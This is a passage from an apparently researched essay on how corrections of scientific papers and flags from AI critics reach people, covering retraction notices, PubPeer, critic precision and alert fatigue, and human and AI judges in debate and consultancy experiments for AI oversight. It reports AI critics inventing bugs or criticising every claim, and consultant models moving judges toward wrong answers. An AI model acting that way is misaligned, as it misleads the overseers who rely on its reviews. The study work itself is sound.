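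The emails also included a short survey. Of 15,667 responses, 80.6% came from authors who said they had been unaware of all the retractions in question. This is strong evidence that ignorance is common, although the responses amount to about 6% of the emails delivered, and authors who already knew may have been less likely to answer. Most of those who wrote back with substantive comments were positive about the project, so resentment at the warning is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

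### Public comments

PubPeer is a website where people can comment on published papers, often under pseudonyms, without the word limits and deadlines that journals impose on letters. Retraction Watch's *Do PubPeer comments make a difference?* (2026) reports that the site now has more than half a million comments, and that 20,784 papers had comments before journals retracted them. That is about 35% of the 59,843 papers retracted since the site opened in 2012. The median gap between the first comment and the retraction was ten months.

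The share is higher for highly cited papers. In *An analysis of PubPeer comments on highly-cited retracted articles* (2026), Dorothy Bishop, a psychologist who blogs as deevybee, examined 800 papers with at least 100 citations each that journals had retracted between 2021 and 2025. Bishop expected 10–20% to have PubPeer comments before retraction, but 58% did. Ten prolific commenters had posted the first comment on 27% of the 800 papers.

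Bishop's 58% is the share of retracted papers that had comments, not the chance that a comment leads to a retraction. That chance depends on how many papers with comments were never retracted. The 58% comes to 464 retracted papers. If PubPeer users had commented on 928 highly cited papers in total, those 464 would be half of them, but if they had commented on 4,640, the same 464 would be only a tenth.

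Even the correct percentage would not show that the comments caused the retractions. An editor may already have been investigating, or the flaw may have been so obvious that the commenter and the editor found it independently. A reader of the blog raised this objection, and Bishop agreed and changed the post's title to remove the reference to PubPeer's "role" in retractions.

Following flagged papers forward in time gives a better estimate. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* identified 243 articles about brain haemorrhage with suspicious images, and recorded what journals had done about them by July 2025. The journals had corrected 46 and retracted 16 because of its findings, about a quarter of the total. They had corrected nine more and retracted three more for other reasons, so crediting the researchers with every correction and retraction would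 have overstated their influence by nearly a fifth. In one case a journal replaced an image without publishing a notice, and added one months later only because the researchers complained. Until then, anyone who had relied on the original image had no way to learn from the journal that it had changed.

Criticising a paper in public may be more likely to get it corrected than writing to the journal privately. In *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature*, Brookes compared papers whose suspected problems had appeared on blogs with papers whose suspected problems had been reported only in private. Else's *Online exposure ‘leads to higher research paper correction rate’* reports that publishers took some corrective action on 23% of the first group and 3.1% of the second. Publicity may embarrass a journal into acting, and it lets other critics add evidence. But the papers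 weren't randomly assigned to the groups, and the publicised cases may have been more serious or better documented. Brookes also cautioned that the sample was small and mostly concerned images in the life sciences.

Public criticism of a paper can develop quickly, but little of it may reach readers. For example, in October 2025 the *BMJ* published a trial of stem cells to prevent heart failure after a heart attack. Three days later, Bishop opened the trial's public data file and saw that 127 of the 396 participants were 65 or older, although the trial was supposed to include only people under 65. The next day another critic reported repeating patterns in the data, which the critics consider proof of fabrication. They posted both findings on PubPeer, and Bishop sent them to the editor.

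Within two weeks, the *BMJ* added an expression of concern to the web page but not to the PDF, so people who had saved the PDF or later received it from a colleague would see no warning. The critics noted that the journal had publicised the paper heavily but had not mentioned the expression of concern on its social media accounts. In January 2026 the critics published an open letter asking for a retraction, and the editor-in-chief replied that the journal was still investigating.

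One group of researchers also emailed nearly 100,000 authors a survey about PubPeer. More than 10,000 of them had received comments on their own papers, and nearly 85,000 had cited a paper with comments. Fewer than 1% responded, Retraction Watch reports. Those who did may have had unusually strong opinions, so their answers are a poor guide to how authors in general react. The lack of response from the rest is also hard to interpret, since people who ignore a survey may still take a comment on their work seriously.

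### AI systems that read retracted papers

Many people now ask an AI model to find or summarise research, so a correction may have to reach the model before it can reach them. The University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors* describes a test by Mike Thelwall, Irini Katsirea and colleagues. They selected 217 papers that had attracted a lot of attention online and had been retracted or called into question. They asked ChatGPT to assess the quality of each paper 30 times, for a total of 6,510 reports.

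None of the reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. ChatGPT gave 190 of the papers relatively high scores, with descriptions such as "internationally excellent". It criticised the lowest-scoring papers for academic weaknesses and described the topics of five as controversial.

In a second test, the researchers took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked ChatGPT ten times whether each was true. It answered yes or gave another positive response about two-thirds of the time. At least one of those claims had been known to be false for over a decade. But a claim in a retracted paper can be true, so the two-thirds figure is not an error rate. Other studies may support the claim, or the journal may have retracted the paper for an unrelated reason.

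The first test is clearer, but it doesn't show why the model failed. ChatGPT may not have had information about the retractions, perhaps because it was trained on copies of the papers without notices, like the *BMJ*'s PDF. Or it may have had the information but not used it, because the researchers asked about the papers' quality, not whether they were still valid. Searching a retraction database would help with the first problem, but the second requires a model that checks a paper's status without being asked.

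The result is also weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, which are far more capable and can often search the web. Developers could test these models by asking for a literature review after presenting the same retracted paper in three ways: without a notice, with the notice attached, and with a direct question about whether it has been retracted. If a model correctly reports the retraction when asked but still relies on the paper in its review, missing information is not the problem.

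### Not knowing, not believing and not acting

Citation counts cannot show why a valid flag had no effect. The paper continues to be cited whether readers never heard of the flag, didn't believe it, or believed it and did nothing.

Errors probably go uncorrected most often because the people who relied on the work don't know about them. Four-fifths of RetractoBot's survey respondents had not known about the retractions, and few papers that cite a criticised article mention the criticism. But the trial by Avenell and colleagues suggests that most errors would remain uncorrected even if everyone knew about them. Replies show that someone had seen the warning in at least 44 of 86 cases, and nine corrections followed. So at most about a fifth of the warnings that were read led to a correction, and a smaller share if some recipients read the emails without replying. At that rate, if someone had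 read every warning, there would have been about 18 corrections instead of nine.

It is unclear how much of the remaining loss is due to disbelief, because a reply does not reveal whether the author accepted the warning. Disbelief is probably less of a problem for retractions, where the journal itself has disowned the paper, than for letters or anonymous comments. In *Post-Publication Critique as Public Accountability for Science*, Dubois, Guaspare and Maddi found that 8,121 author replies on PubPeer ranged from denial to acknowledgement. Disbelief may also be correct for this kind of criticism, since a reader who keeps citing a paper after reading a mistaken letter about it has done nothing wrong.

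Inaction has more ordinary explanations. To correct a systematic review, its authors have to remove the bad trials, redo the calculations, rewrite the conclusions and persuade the journal to publish the correction. They may have moved on to other projects, and they get little credit for a correction. The number of comments about data integrity has also overwhelmed institutions that treat every one as a possible allegation of misconduct, according to *The PubPeer conundrum* (2024).

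A warning is therefore more likely to help if it appears when somebody is about to use the work, and if ignoring it takes more effort than heeding it. Chen and colleagues suggest that journals could automatically check the references in new manuscripts and ask authors to justify citing retracted or criticised papers. This would reach the future users whom RetractoBot's emails missed, while they can still fix the problem by deleting a sentence rather than reopening a finished paper. Avenell and colleagues propose marking every publication that cites retracted work until its authors resolve the concern. Readers would then see a warning even if the authors did nothing, whereas at present the paper would still look sound.

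The judge in an AI debate experiment always knows about the critique because it arrives with the answer. Outside the experiment, somebody may already have copied the answer into a report, a program or another model's instructions by the time a critic finds the flaw. The flag then has to reach everyone who used the answer, just as a correction in science has to reach everyone who relied on the paper. Unlike journals, developers can log where a system's outputs go. If later steps in an automated process use an answer, the system can pause or mark those steps as soon as a judge upholds a flag against it, until somebody rechecks them. It cannot do this for text that a person has pasted elsewhere, so anyone using that text would still depend on a notice they may never see.

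## How false alarms affect the attention a critic gets

The recipient of a flag may decide not to check it, and this can be reasonable. Checking takes time, and if most of a critic's past flags were false alarms, the next one probably is too.

Besides its recall, the share of real flaws that it catches, a critic has a precision, the share of its flags that are valid. Precision depends on the work as well as on the critic, because a critic that reads mostly correct answers has few chances to be right and many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, and reads 1,000 answers:

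| | A quarter of answers are wrong | One in twenty is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 250 | 50 |
| Valid flags (80% of wrong answers) | 200 | 40 |
| False alarms (20% of right answers) | 150 | 190 |
| Precision | 57% | 17% |

The general formula, an application of Bayes' rule, is

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

where b is the share of answers that are wrong, r is the critic's recall and f is the share of right answers that it flags.

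When one answer in twenty is wrong, even catching every error would raise the critic's precision only to 21%. For 57% of its flags to be correct again, the critic would have to cut the share of right answers it flags from 20% to about 3%. This is a problem for AI oversight because models make fewer mistakes as they improve. If a critic doesn't improve along with them, false alarms will make up a growing share of its flags.

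### When a flag is worth checking

A flag deserves a check if

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the flag is valid, L is the loss that the recipient avoids by finding the flaw, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes $10 of a programmer's time and catching the bug saves $50. The programmer should check any flag with more than a 20% chance of being valid. That means checking the critic's flags when a quarter of answers are wrong, and ignoring them when one in twenty is. If the bug would cost $1,000, the threshold falls to 1% and the flags deserve a check in both cases.

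L includes only losses that the check can prevent. It is smaller if the recipient would probably miss the flaw even when looking for it, or can't change the work.

Sorting through many poor flags can be worthwhile when a lot is at stake. *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* (Mohnblatt, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini model found a bug in a cryptography paper that experts had celebrated. The model also produced less relevant complaints, but the bug was fatal to the paper's main claim, and the authors removed it.

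Authors may also tolerate false alarms because they know their own work well enough to dismiss them quickly. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI critic reviewed more than 4,700 papers before their authors submitted them to two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML. Among the 857 authors who responded to a survey, only 56% of the STOC group and 65% of the ICML group said the feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact, but more than 90% of each group called it mostly or very helpful. Those who responded may have been more enthusiastic than the rest.

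The rule treats each flag separately, but recipients often have a fixed amount of time. Suppose one answer in twenty is wrong and a recipient can check 50 flags. The critic in the table raises 230 flags, and a random 50 would include about nine valid ones. A more cautious critic that flags only 50% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones raises 44 flags, of which 25 are valid. The recipient can check all 44, and so finds nearly three times as many wrong answers with the cautious critic, despite its lower recall.

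### Bugs found and bugs invented

The same trade-off applied to early AI critics. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to list as many flaws as they could in short summaries. Those who also saw eight critiques by a model found about 50% more flaws. When the writer had planted a flaw to mislead readers, people found it 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without.

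The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the critiques valid when people had help and 73% when they didn't. Help raised recall with almost no loss of precision, perhaps because people chose which of the model's critiques to use. The researchers made the model critique every summary, even a perfect one, and used separate scores to estimate whether a summary had a flaw and whether a critique was any good. They also warned that too many invalid critiques would waste people's time.

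Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to find bugs in code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than contractors who reviewed the code unaided. But critiques with more claims were more likely to include a trivial complaint or an invented bug as well as the real one. Models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones.

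The researchers found a way to adjust this balance without retraining the critic. They generated several critiques of the same code and scored each one for quality, with a bonus for every passage it flagged. Raising the bonus selected longer critiques that reported more real bugs and more invented ones. The researchers did not know which setting would most help the people who used the critiques. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and included fewer invented ones. McAleese and colleagues nevertheless called the critic's rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints "still quite high".

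Errors in whole scientific papers were harder for models to find. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, May 2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers containing 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best of the ten models tested, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, so about 15 in 16 of its flags counted as false alarms. When a model read the same papers eight times, it rarely found the same errors again.

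By December 2025, a checker built on GPT-5 had much better results. It used one instance of the model to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, and another to re-examine each flag and remove false alarms. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) reviewed 316 of its flags in 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They also planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that team members had co-written, and the checker found 60% of them.

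The reviewers considered only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive, meaning they might change a result or confuse a typical reader. For someone who cares only about such mistakes, 27% of the flags were useful. A recipient who has just checked several misprints may reasonably expect the next flag to point to another one, and skip it.

### AI critics in 2026

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well models detect known errors in economics papers about public policy. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors, and eighteen months later, in July 2026, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The 99% figure is for papers with a single error, and recall fell when papers had several. The models' confidence scores were too unreliable to show which papers needed no human review.

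Running a critic repeatedly can raise recall, but it also produces many more false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that raises ten issues each time it reads a paper and has a 10% chance of finding the critical error. After ten readings, a person has about 100 issues to sort through, and if the readings are independent, there is still a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of them is the critical error. Their tool instead divides the paper into sections, gives the hardest ones the most computing time, then merges the reports and searches the web for signs of invented claims. It found 26 of 29 mathematical errors taken from SPOT, while a single reading by the underlying model found 16.

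Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured false alarms as well as recall. They planted 357 errors in copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, and tested twelve AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. For most reviewers, fewer than 10% of the flags on copies without planted errors were clearly false, though panels of AI models made most of these judgments.

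Flags about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. A recipient should therefore estimate p from the critic's record on the same kind of flag, because its overall average will be too high for some kinds and too low for others.

The share of a critic's flags that are false can be misleading on its own, because it can rise even when the critic raises fewer false alarms and catches more planted errors. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 more detailed instructions for the machine-learning papers, its false alarms fell from 12 to 9 and its recall on planted errors rose from 64% to 81%. But its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so the share that were false rose from 9% to 13%.

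Results outside these tests vary widely. In November 2026, an audit using Claude Opus 5.5 reported 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. According to *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026), many of these were the AI's own mistakes, which experts spotted quickly. The first item on the list was an objection to a paper's claim that simulations matched observations. Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, thought the paper's claim was perhaps generous but had evidence behind it. Durrett complains that people ended up spending their time fixing the AI's errors. Torrey examined only a few of the 872 reported errors, so the precision of the full list is unknown.

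A month earlier, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez had a much better experience using AI to check a few dozen papers in familiar research areas (*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, 2026). The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. This is encouraging, but a critic whose flags are right only 55% of the time would be right five times in a row about one time in twenty. Castillo-Ramirez also had the expertise to check every flag before reporting it, which is much harder to do with 872 flags across a whole field.

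### Why precision on different tasks isn't comparable

SPOT's 6.1% precision and the GPT-5 checker's 83.2% seven months later can't be compared directly, because the two studies counted false alarms differently. Son and colleagues treated any flag that wasn't on their list as false, and the list had only 1.1 errors per paper because it was limited to those the papers' authors had acknowledged. Based on its recall and precision, o3 must have raised about 315 flags, so even if these had included all 91 listed errors, its precision would have been only 29%. Bianchi and colleagues accepted any real mistake, however small, and their checker flagged an average of 4.7 per paper.

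Son and colleagues defend their method with case studies by experts, which led them to think the models were very unlikely to have found real errors missing from the list. They may be right about those models, whose mistakes resembled a student's misunderstandings, but the same method could badly underrate a better critic.

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) planted a false claim in a set of source passages and had three AI models answer questions using the altered passages. The same three models then checked all the answers against the original passages, without being told about the planted claim. Flags on answers that had not repeated the planted claim were automatically labeled apparent false alarms. People reviewed 25 of these flags and found no genuine false alarms. Some flags identified other real errors, while in other cases the label was wrong or the truth was unclear.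 The 25 were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate an overall rate, but they show that apparent false alarms need checking too.

The GPT-5 checker's precision figure may be too high, because the study's authors confirmed its flags themselves and may have been generous. They also drew the 60 papers from those in which the checker had already flagged a potentially substantive mistake, so its precision on an ordinary paper could be different.

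A single tool's precision can vary widely between tasks. The automated paper checker in *sciwrite-lint* (2026) found 67 of 68 planted citation and cross-reference errors with no false alarms. When it ran all its checks on real papers, it produced 65 findings per paper. Another AI model reviewed a selection of the top findings and judged 14% true, 60% false and the rest uncertain. Many of the false ones came from a crude search for references by title, so a user could reasonably ignore findings from that search and still trust the tool on broken cross-references.

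### Critics that criticise everything

If a critic flags right answers at the same rate as wrong ones, its flags carry no information about which answers are wrong. In the formula, r then equals f, and precision is the share of all answers that are wrong.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, asked six models for a statistical review of claims about business and public health. Every model criticised every claim, including the valid ones. When a claim had an impossibly narrow confidence interval, each model identified that flaw at least 95% of the time, but no model identified an impossible p-value more than 23% of the time. A recipient therefore learns nothing from the fact that such a model objected, but may learn something from the specific flaw it identifies.

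Telling the models to be careful only partly helped. Pradhan and Goley also asked them to estimate a quantity from four sources that disagreed, and measured how much they relied on one source, from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (adopting its estimate). An instruction to verify each source's statistics made all six models rely less on valid statistics as well as impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley call this effect "blanket skepticism", but the term fits some models better than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reliance fell by 0.15 for impossible statistics and 0.17 for valid ones. Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and 0.05 for valid ones, so it could at least partly tell the two kinds apart.

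Similar behaviour appears with whole papers. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that three open-weight models claimed to find "clear errors" in most of the published articles they read, and one did so in almost all. A manual check of some of these claims found that some were wrong and others identified real but minor errors, such as a missing decimal point. Asking a model to find errors may encourage it to claim some, and so may training that rewards it for convincing a judge.

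A high percentage of flaws caught can hide excessive flagging. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, built AI critics to inspect AI-generated video adverts. One critic compared the product in each scene with catalogue photos. It flagged 91% of the scenes where human reviewers marked the product as wrong, but it also flagged 70% of all scenes, so flagging the same number at random would have caught about 70% of the wrong ones. The reviewers also saw the critic's flags while they worked, and accepting a flag automatically marked the scene, so the 91% partly measures how often they accepted its flags.

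Agarwaal and colleagues ran a better test of the critic on 120 scenes that people had labelled without seeing its output. The critic caught 26 of the 29 defective scenes and flagged 30 of the 91 clean ones, for a precision of 46%. It therefore did much better than chance, even though it flagged so many scenes.

A stricter setting would have raised precision to 71% but caught only 15 of the 29 defects. It would have produced about 21 flags, compared with 56 at the looser setting. The looser setting therefore adds about 35 flags and catches 11 more defects, so only about 31% of the extra flags are valid. The choice between settings should rest on this figure, which is well below the looser setting's overall precision of 46%. By the checking rule, the extra flags are worthwhile if missing a defect is more than about three times as bad as having to check a flag. The researchers chose the looser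 setting because a reviewer can reject a false flag with one click, while a missed defect can reach customers.

### Alert fatigue

After enough false alarms, recipients may start to dismiss valid flags too. In medicine, this is called alert fatigue. Hospital software warns clinicians when a prescription might be dangerous, for example because of an allergy, and clinicians override many of these alerts. Overriding can be reasonable when the alert doesn't matter for that patient, but clinicians who get used to it may also dismiss an important warning.

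Reviewers may dismiss flags because the flags are poor, so frequent dismissal doesn't prove fatigue. Agarwaal and colleagues also built a critic that listened for mispronounced words in the adverts, and reviewers rejected 153 of its 187 flags. In a separate test against labels from people who had heard only the audio, 28 of its 90 flags were right, so many of the rejections were probably justified.

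Frequent flags don't always wear down attention. One of the same reviewers saw 60 adverts both with and without the critics' flags. Without them, the share of scenes the reviewer marked as showing the product incorrectly fell from 25% in the first 20 adverts to 12% in the last 20. With them, it was 61% in the first 20 and 59% in the last 20. The software required a vote on every flag, which may have kept the reviewer engaged, though the reviewer could have voted without checking the scene.

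Google limits false alarms to keep its programmers' trust. Its static analysis tools look for likely bugs in code without running it, and show warnings to programmers during code review. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues (2018) explain in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* that the company requires fewer than 10% of a check's warnings to be "effective false positives", meaning that programmers saw them and took no positive action. Programmers can click a button to report that a warning is not useful, and Google can disable a check that attracts too many reports.

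By this definition, a correct warning counts as a false alarm if the developer doesn't understand it and does nothing. That makes sense if the aim is to keep people reading warnings, because a warning nobody understands wastes their time even if it is right. Using the definition for AI oversight would be risky, because recipients may reject a valid flag to avoid delaying a release. The critic would then appear imprecise, and the company might switch off a check that was working.

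A 10% limit is also too strict for serious flaws. If missing a flaw would cost a hundred times as much as a check, any flag with more than a 1% chance of being valid is worth checking. A critic that had to be right 90% of the time would leave out most of these flags. An organisation can apply a strict limit to routine flags and send uncertain but potentially serious ones to people whose job is to check them. It should also have someone check a random sample of dismissed flags, because recipients who have stopped checking a critic's flags can't notice that it has improved.

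## Why judges keep believing an answer after it is criticised

A judge may check a valid flag and still believe the answer. One reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. When the answer comes from a machine, that initial belief can come from automation bias, the tendency to assume that a computer's solution is right and pay too little attention to signs that it isn't. Even people who accept a correction may keep reasoning from the information it corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect.

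### Reasoning from a claim one knows to be false

In a classic experiment, the psychologists Johnson and Seifert had people read a series of short statements about a warehouse fire. An early statement implied that someone had carelessly stored flammable liquids in a closet, and a later one corrected this. When the researchers asked what could have caused the explosions in the fire, many readers still mentioned the liquids. According to *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures of the continued-influence effect*, this happens even when people remember the correction or researchers have warned them about the effect.

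Experimenters also test people who never see the correction and people who are never told about the liquids. A correction usually reduces readers' reliance on the false cause. But according to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, they often still rely on it more than people who never heard of that cause.

Readers have nothing to gain from blaming the liquids, so stubbornness is an unlikely explanation. *You don't have to tell a story!* describes two others: people may fail to build the correction into their picture of the event, or they may recall some details but not others. *The inhibitory impact of collaboration on the continued influence effect of misinformation* (2024) sets out a theory that anything people have read can come back to mind, whether or not it is true, so a correction has to compete with the original claim.

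Researchers disagree about the size of the effect. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation still had a small influence after correction (a correlation of −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation), which was only just statistically significant. An earlier meta-analysis of similar size, *Debunking*, put the remaining influence at between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations, at least seven times as much.

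Some of the confusion in this field comes from mixing up how much belief a correction removes with how much it leaves. Suppose people rate a claim's likelihood at 20 out of 100 if they have never heard it, 80 after hearing it, and 40 after a correction. The correction has removed 40 points of belief but left it 20 points above the starting level. In 2023, Chan and Albarracin published a meta-analysis of misinformation about science that combined the two measures into one score, where zero means that corrections removed as much belief as they left. The score was not significantly different from zero. Butler and colleagues objected that other researchers were citing this result as evidence that corrections barely work, and counted 18 such papers among 52. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) counted only six, and pointed out that corrections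 on their own had an effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Experiments on AI critiques should report both how far the critique moved judges and how much more those judges still believe the answer than judges who never saw it.

Corrections work better when they replace the false explanation with another than when they only declare it wrong, according to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*. A reader told only that the liquids did not cause the fire is left with a fire that has no cause, and the liquids still fit the story. The paper recommends an alternative that explains as much as the original and is about as complex. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found a related pattern in 65 studies. Appeals to coherence, which fit the facts into a consistent account, had a correlation of 0.55 with belief change, compared with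 0.35 for corrections overall. They also did better than fact-checking and appeals to credibility. But corrections had far less effect on real-world misinformation (0.14) than on misinformation that researchers had invented (0.48), so experiments like the warehouse fire may make corrections look more effective than they are.

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections are weaker when the false claim came from a credible source, when people have heard it repeatedly, or when the correction comes late. An AI answer can meet all three conditions if the model has a good record, other documents repeat its answer, and the critic finds the flaw a week later. Corrections worked better when they came from the source of the false claim, so a model that withdraws its own answer may convince a judge more easily than an outside critic.

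### Judges who know the model's answer

A judge can reasonably keep believing an answer after it is criticised. In the earlier example where one answer in twenty was wrong, a flagged answer had only a 17% chance of being wrong. A judge is biased only if they give the flag less weight than they should.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied judges who had good reason to trust a model. They told people that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and chose questions so that it was right on 75% of them. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants made a first guess, questioned the model, then answered again. Half also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it.

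Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the answers it gave when the researchers asked it directly. Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and only 72 of the 192 (38%) answered it correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. In 20 of these 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant caught it in a contradiction or worked out the answer by combining its replies. Looking for contradictions would not help against a model that is consistently wrong.

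Reading arguments for both answers made no significant difference to overall accuracy (73% with them, 69% without), but it did help when the model was wrong. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a 16-point improvement on those would raise overall accuracy by just four points, which a study of this size could easily miss. The researchers had not planned to compare accuracy on those questions separately, so the comparison needs repeating. They note that *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found a similar benefit with AI judges, although those judges also became less accurate when the model was right.

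The second study gave judges much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about twenty minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. The list did not help. Freelancers who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful.

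Doing their own research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, including people who could earn $15 for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants became more confident in the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. For example, a wrong legal answer might quote a statute accurately and then misapply it. Someone who looks up the statute will find the quotation correct and may then trust the rest of the answer.

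Another ten people did the same research without seeing the model's answers, and averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for people who saw the answers but not the list. Two of the ten did better than all 106 freelancers, and two did worse than almost all of them. The group was tiny and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, but the result suggests that seeing an answer moves both good and bad judges' accuracy towards the model's. If so, it wastes the ability of the best judges, who are the most likely to catch the model's mistakes.

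In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer factual questions correctly. Participants may have succeeded by answering the questions they knew and copying the model's answers to the rest. This strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the judge can.

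A judge can be influenced by a model's answer without seeing it. Recchia and colleagues use the term "implicit consultancy" for cases where judges can guess what the model would claim. For example, someone testing whether a model is telling the truth about being safe already knows it will claim to be safe, and may work for a company that hopes the claim is true.

### Judges who hear both sides

In many debate experiments, researchers assign each debater a side, so the judge does not know which answer the AI would have chosen. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used this design in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* to test whether debate can overcome judges' existing beliefs. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims were true, such as a claim that cloth masks block less than surgical ones. In 448 sessions, two copies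 of GPT-4o argued opposite sides and the judge could question them. In another 448, a single consultant argued for a randomly chosen side.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Debate's final lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 |

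Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Its lead over consultancy was larger among mainstream judges, mainly because consultancy made them less accurate. Among sceptics, the lead was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant, and 2.7 of those points were there before the sessions began. In their published abstract, which also covers claims about climate change, Rahman and colleagues report an overall lead for debate of between 4% and 10%.

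Many of these judges were too ready to change their minds. When a consultant disagreed with a judge's first answer, the judge ended up agreeing with the consultant 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% of the time if the consultant was wrong. This happened less often in debate. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 9% of debate sessions, compared with 23% of consultancy sessions.

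In their October 2026 study of 507 people, Carro and colleagues chose topics on which few people have strong views, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. They first asked participants about a general belief, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and then about a specific claim that depended on it. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who each read one debate. Of the 54 who were wrong at first, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer, while only four (11%) of the 38 who were right switched to the wrong one. Consultancy, in which 80 people each talked to a single consultant, did not favour the right answer. Of the 39 who were wrong at first, 16 (41%) switched, as did 18 (44%) of the 41 who were right. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than after debate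 (58 to 68).

Judges who started with a false general belief improved from 20% to 44% accuracy after debate, so most still chose the wrong answer. Those who were less confident beforehand gained about four points more than the others, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction affects related reasoning, as the warehouse-fire experiment did. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For example, someone might read about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s and then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. If the debate had changed their general belief, they should also have done better on the new question. They got 58.4% right, after getting 50.6% right on the original question, but this was not significantly better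 than guessing. Carro and colleagues think the benefit transfers, because people who answered the question they had seen debated got a similar score, 57.6%. But the margin of error on that comparison is about plus or minus 14 points, so the benefit may have transferred fully or not at all.

### Weaker AI judges

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so there were more right answers for debate to overturn than wrong ones to fix. AI judges have gained more from debate in experiments where only the debaters could read the source text.

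The researchers also told models to hold a true or a false general belief. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose slightly if the belief was true (from 91% to 93%) and fell if it was false (from 13% to 8%). A debate always includes a case for what the judge already believes, so a biased judge can become more biased. But Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% with a false belief, so this did not happen to every model. A model told to hold a belief may be role-playing, so these results are weak evidence about beliefs it has picked up in training.

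Rahman and colleagues had better results with similar instructions. They gave GPT-4o personas that matched the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, and the model judged 78.5% of the debated claims correctly, compared with 69.8% without a persona. Carro and colleagues suggest that the two studies may differ in how strongly the instructions overrode what the models already knew.

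### Panels of judges

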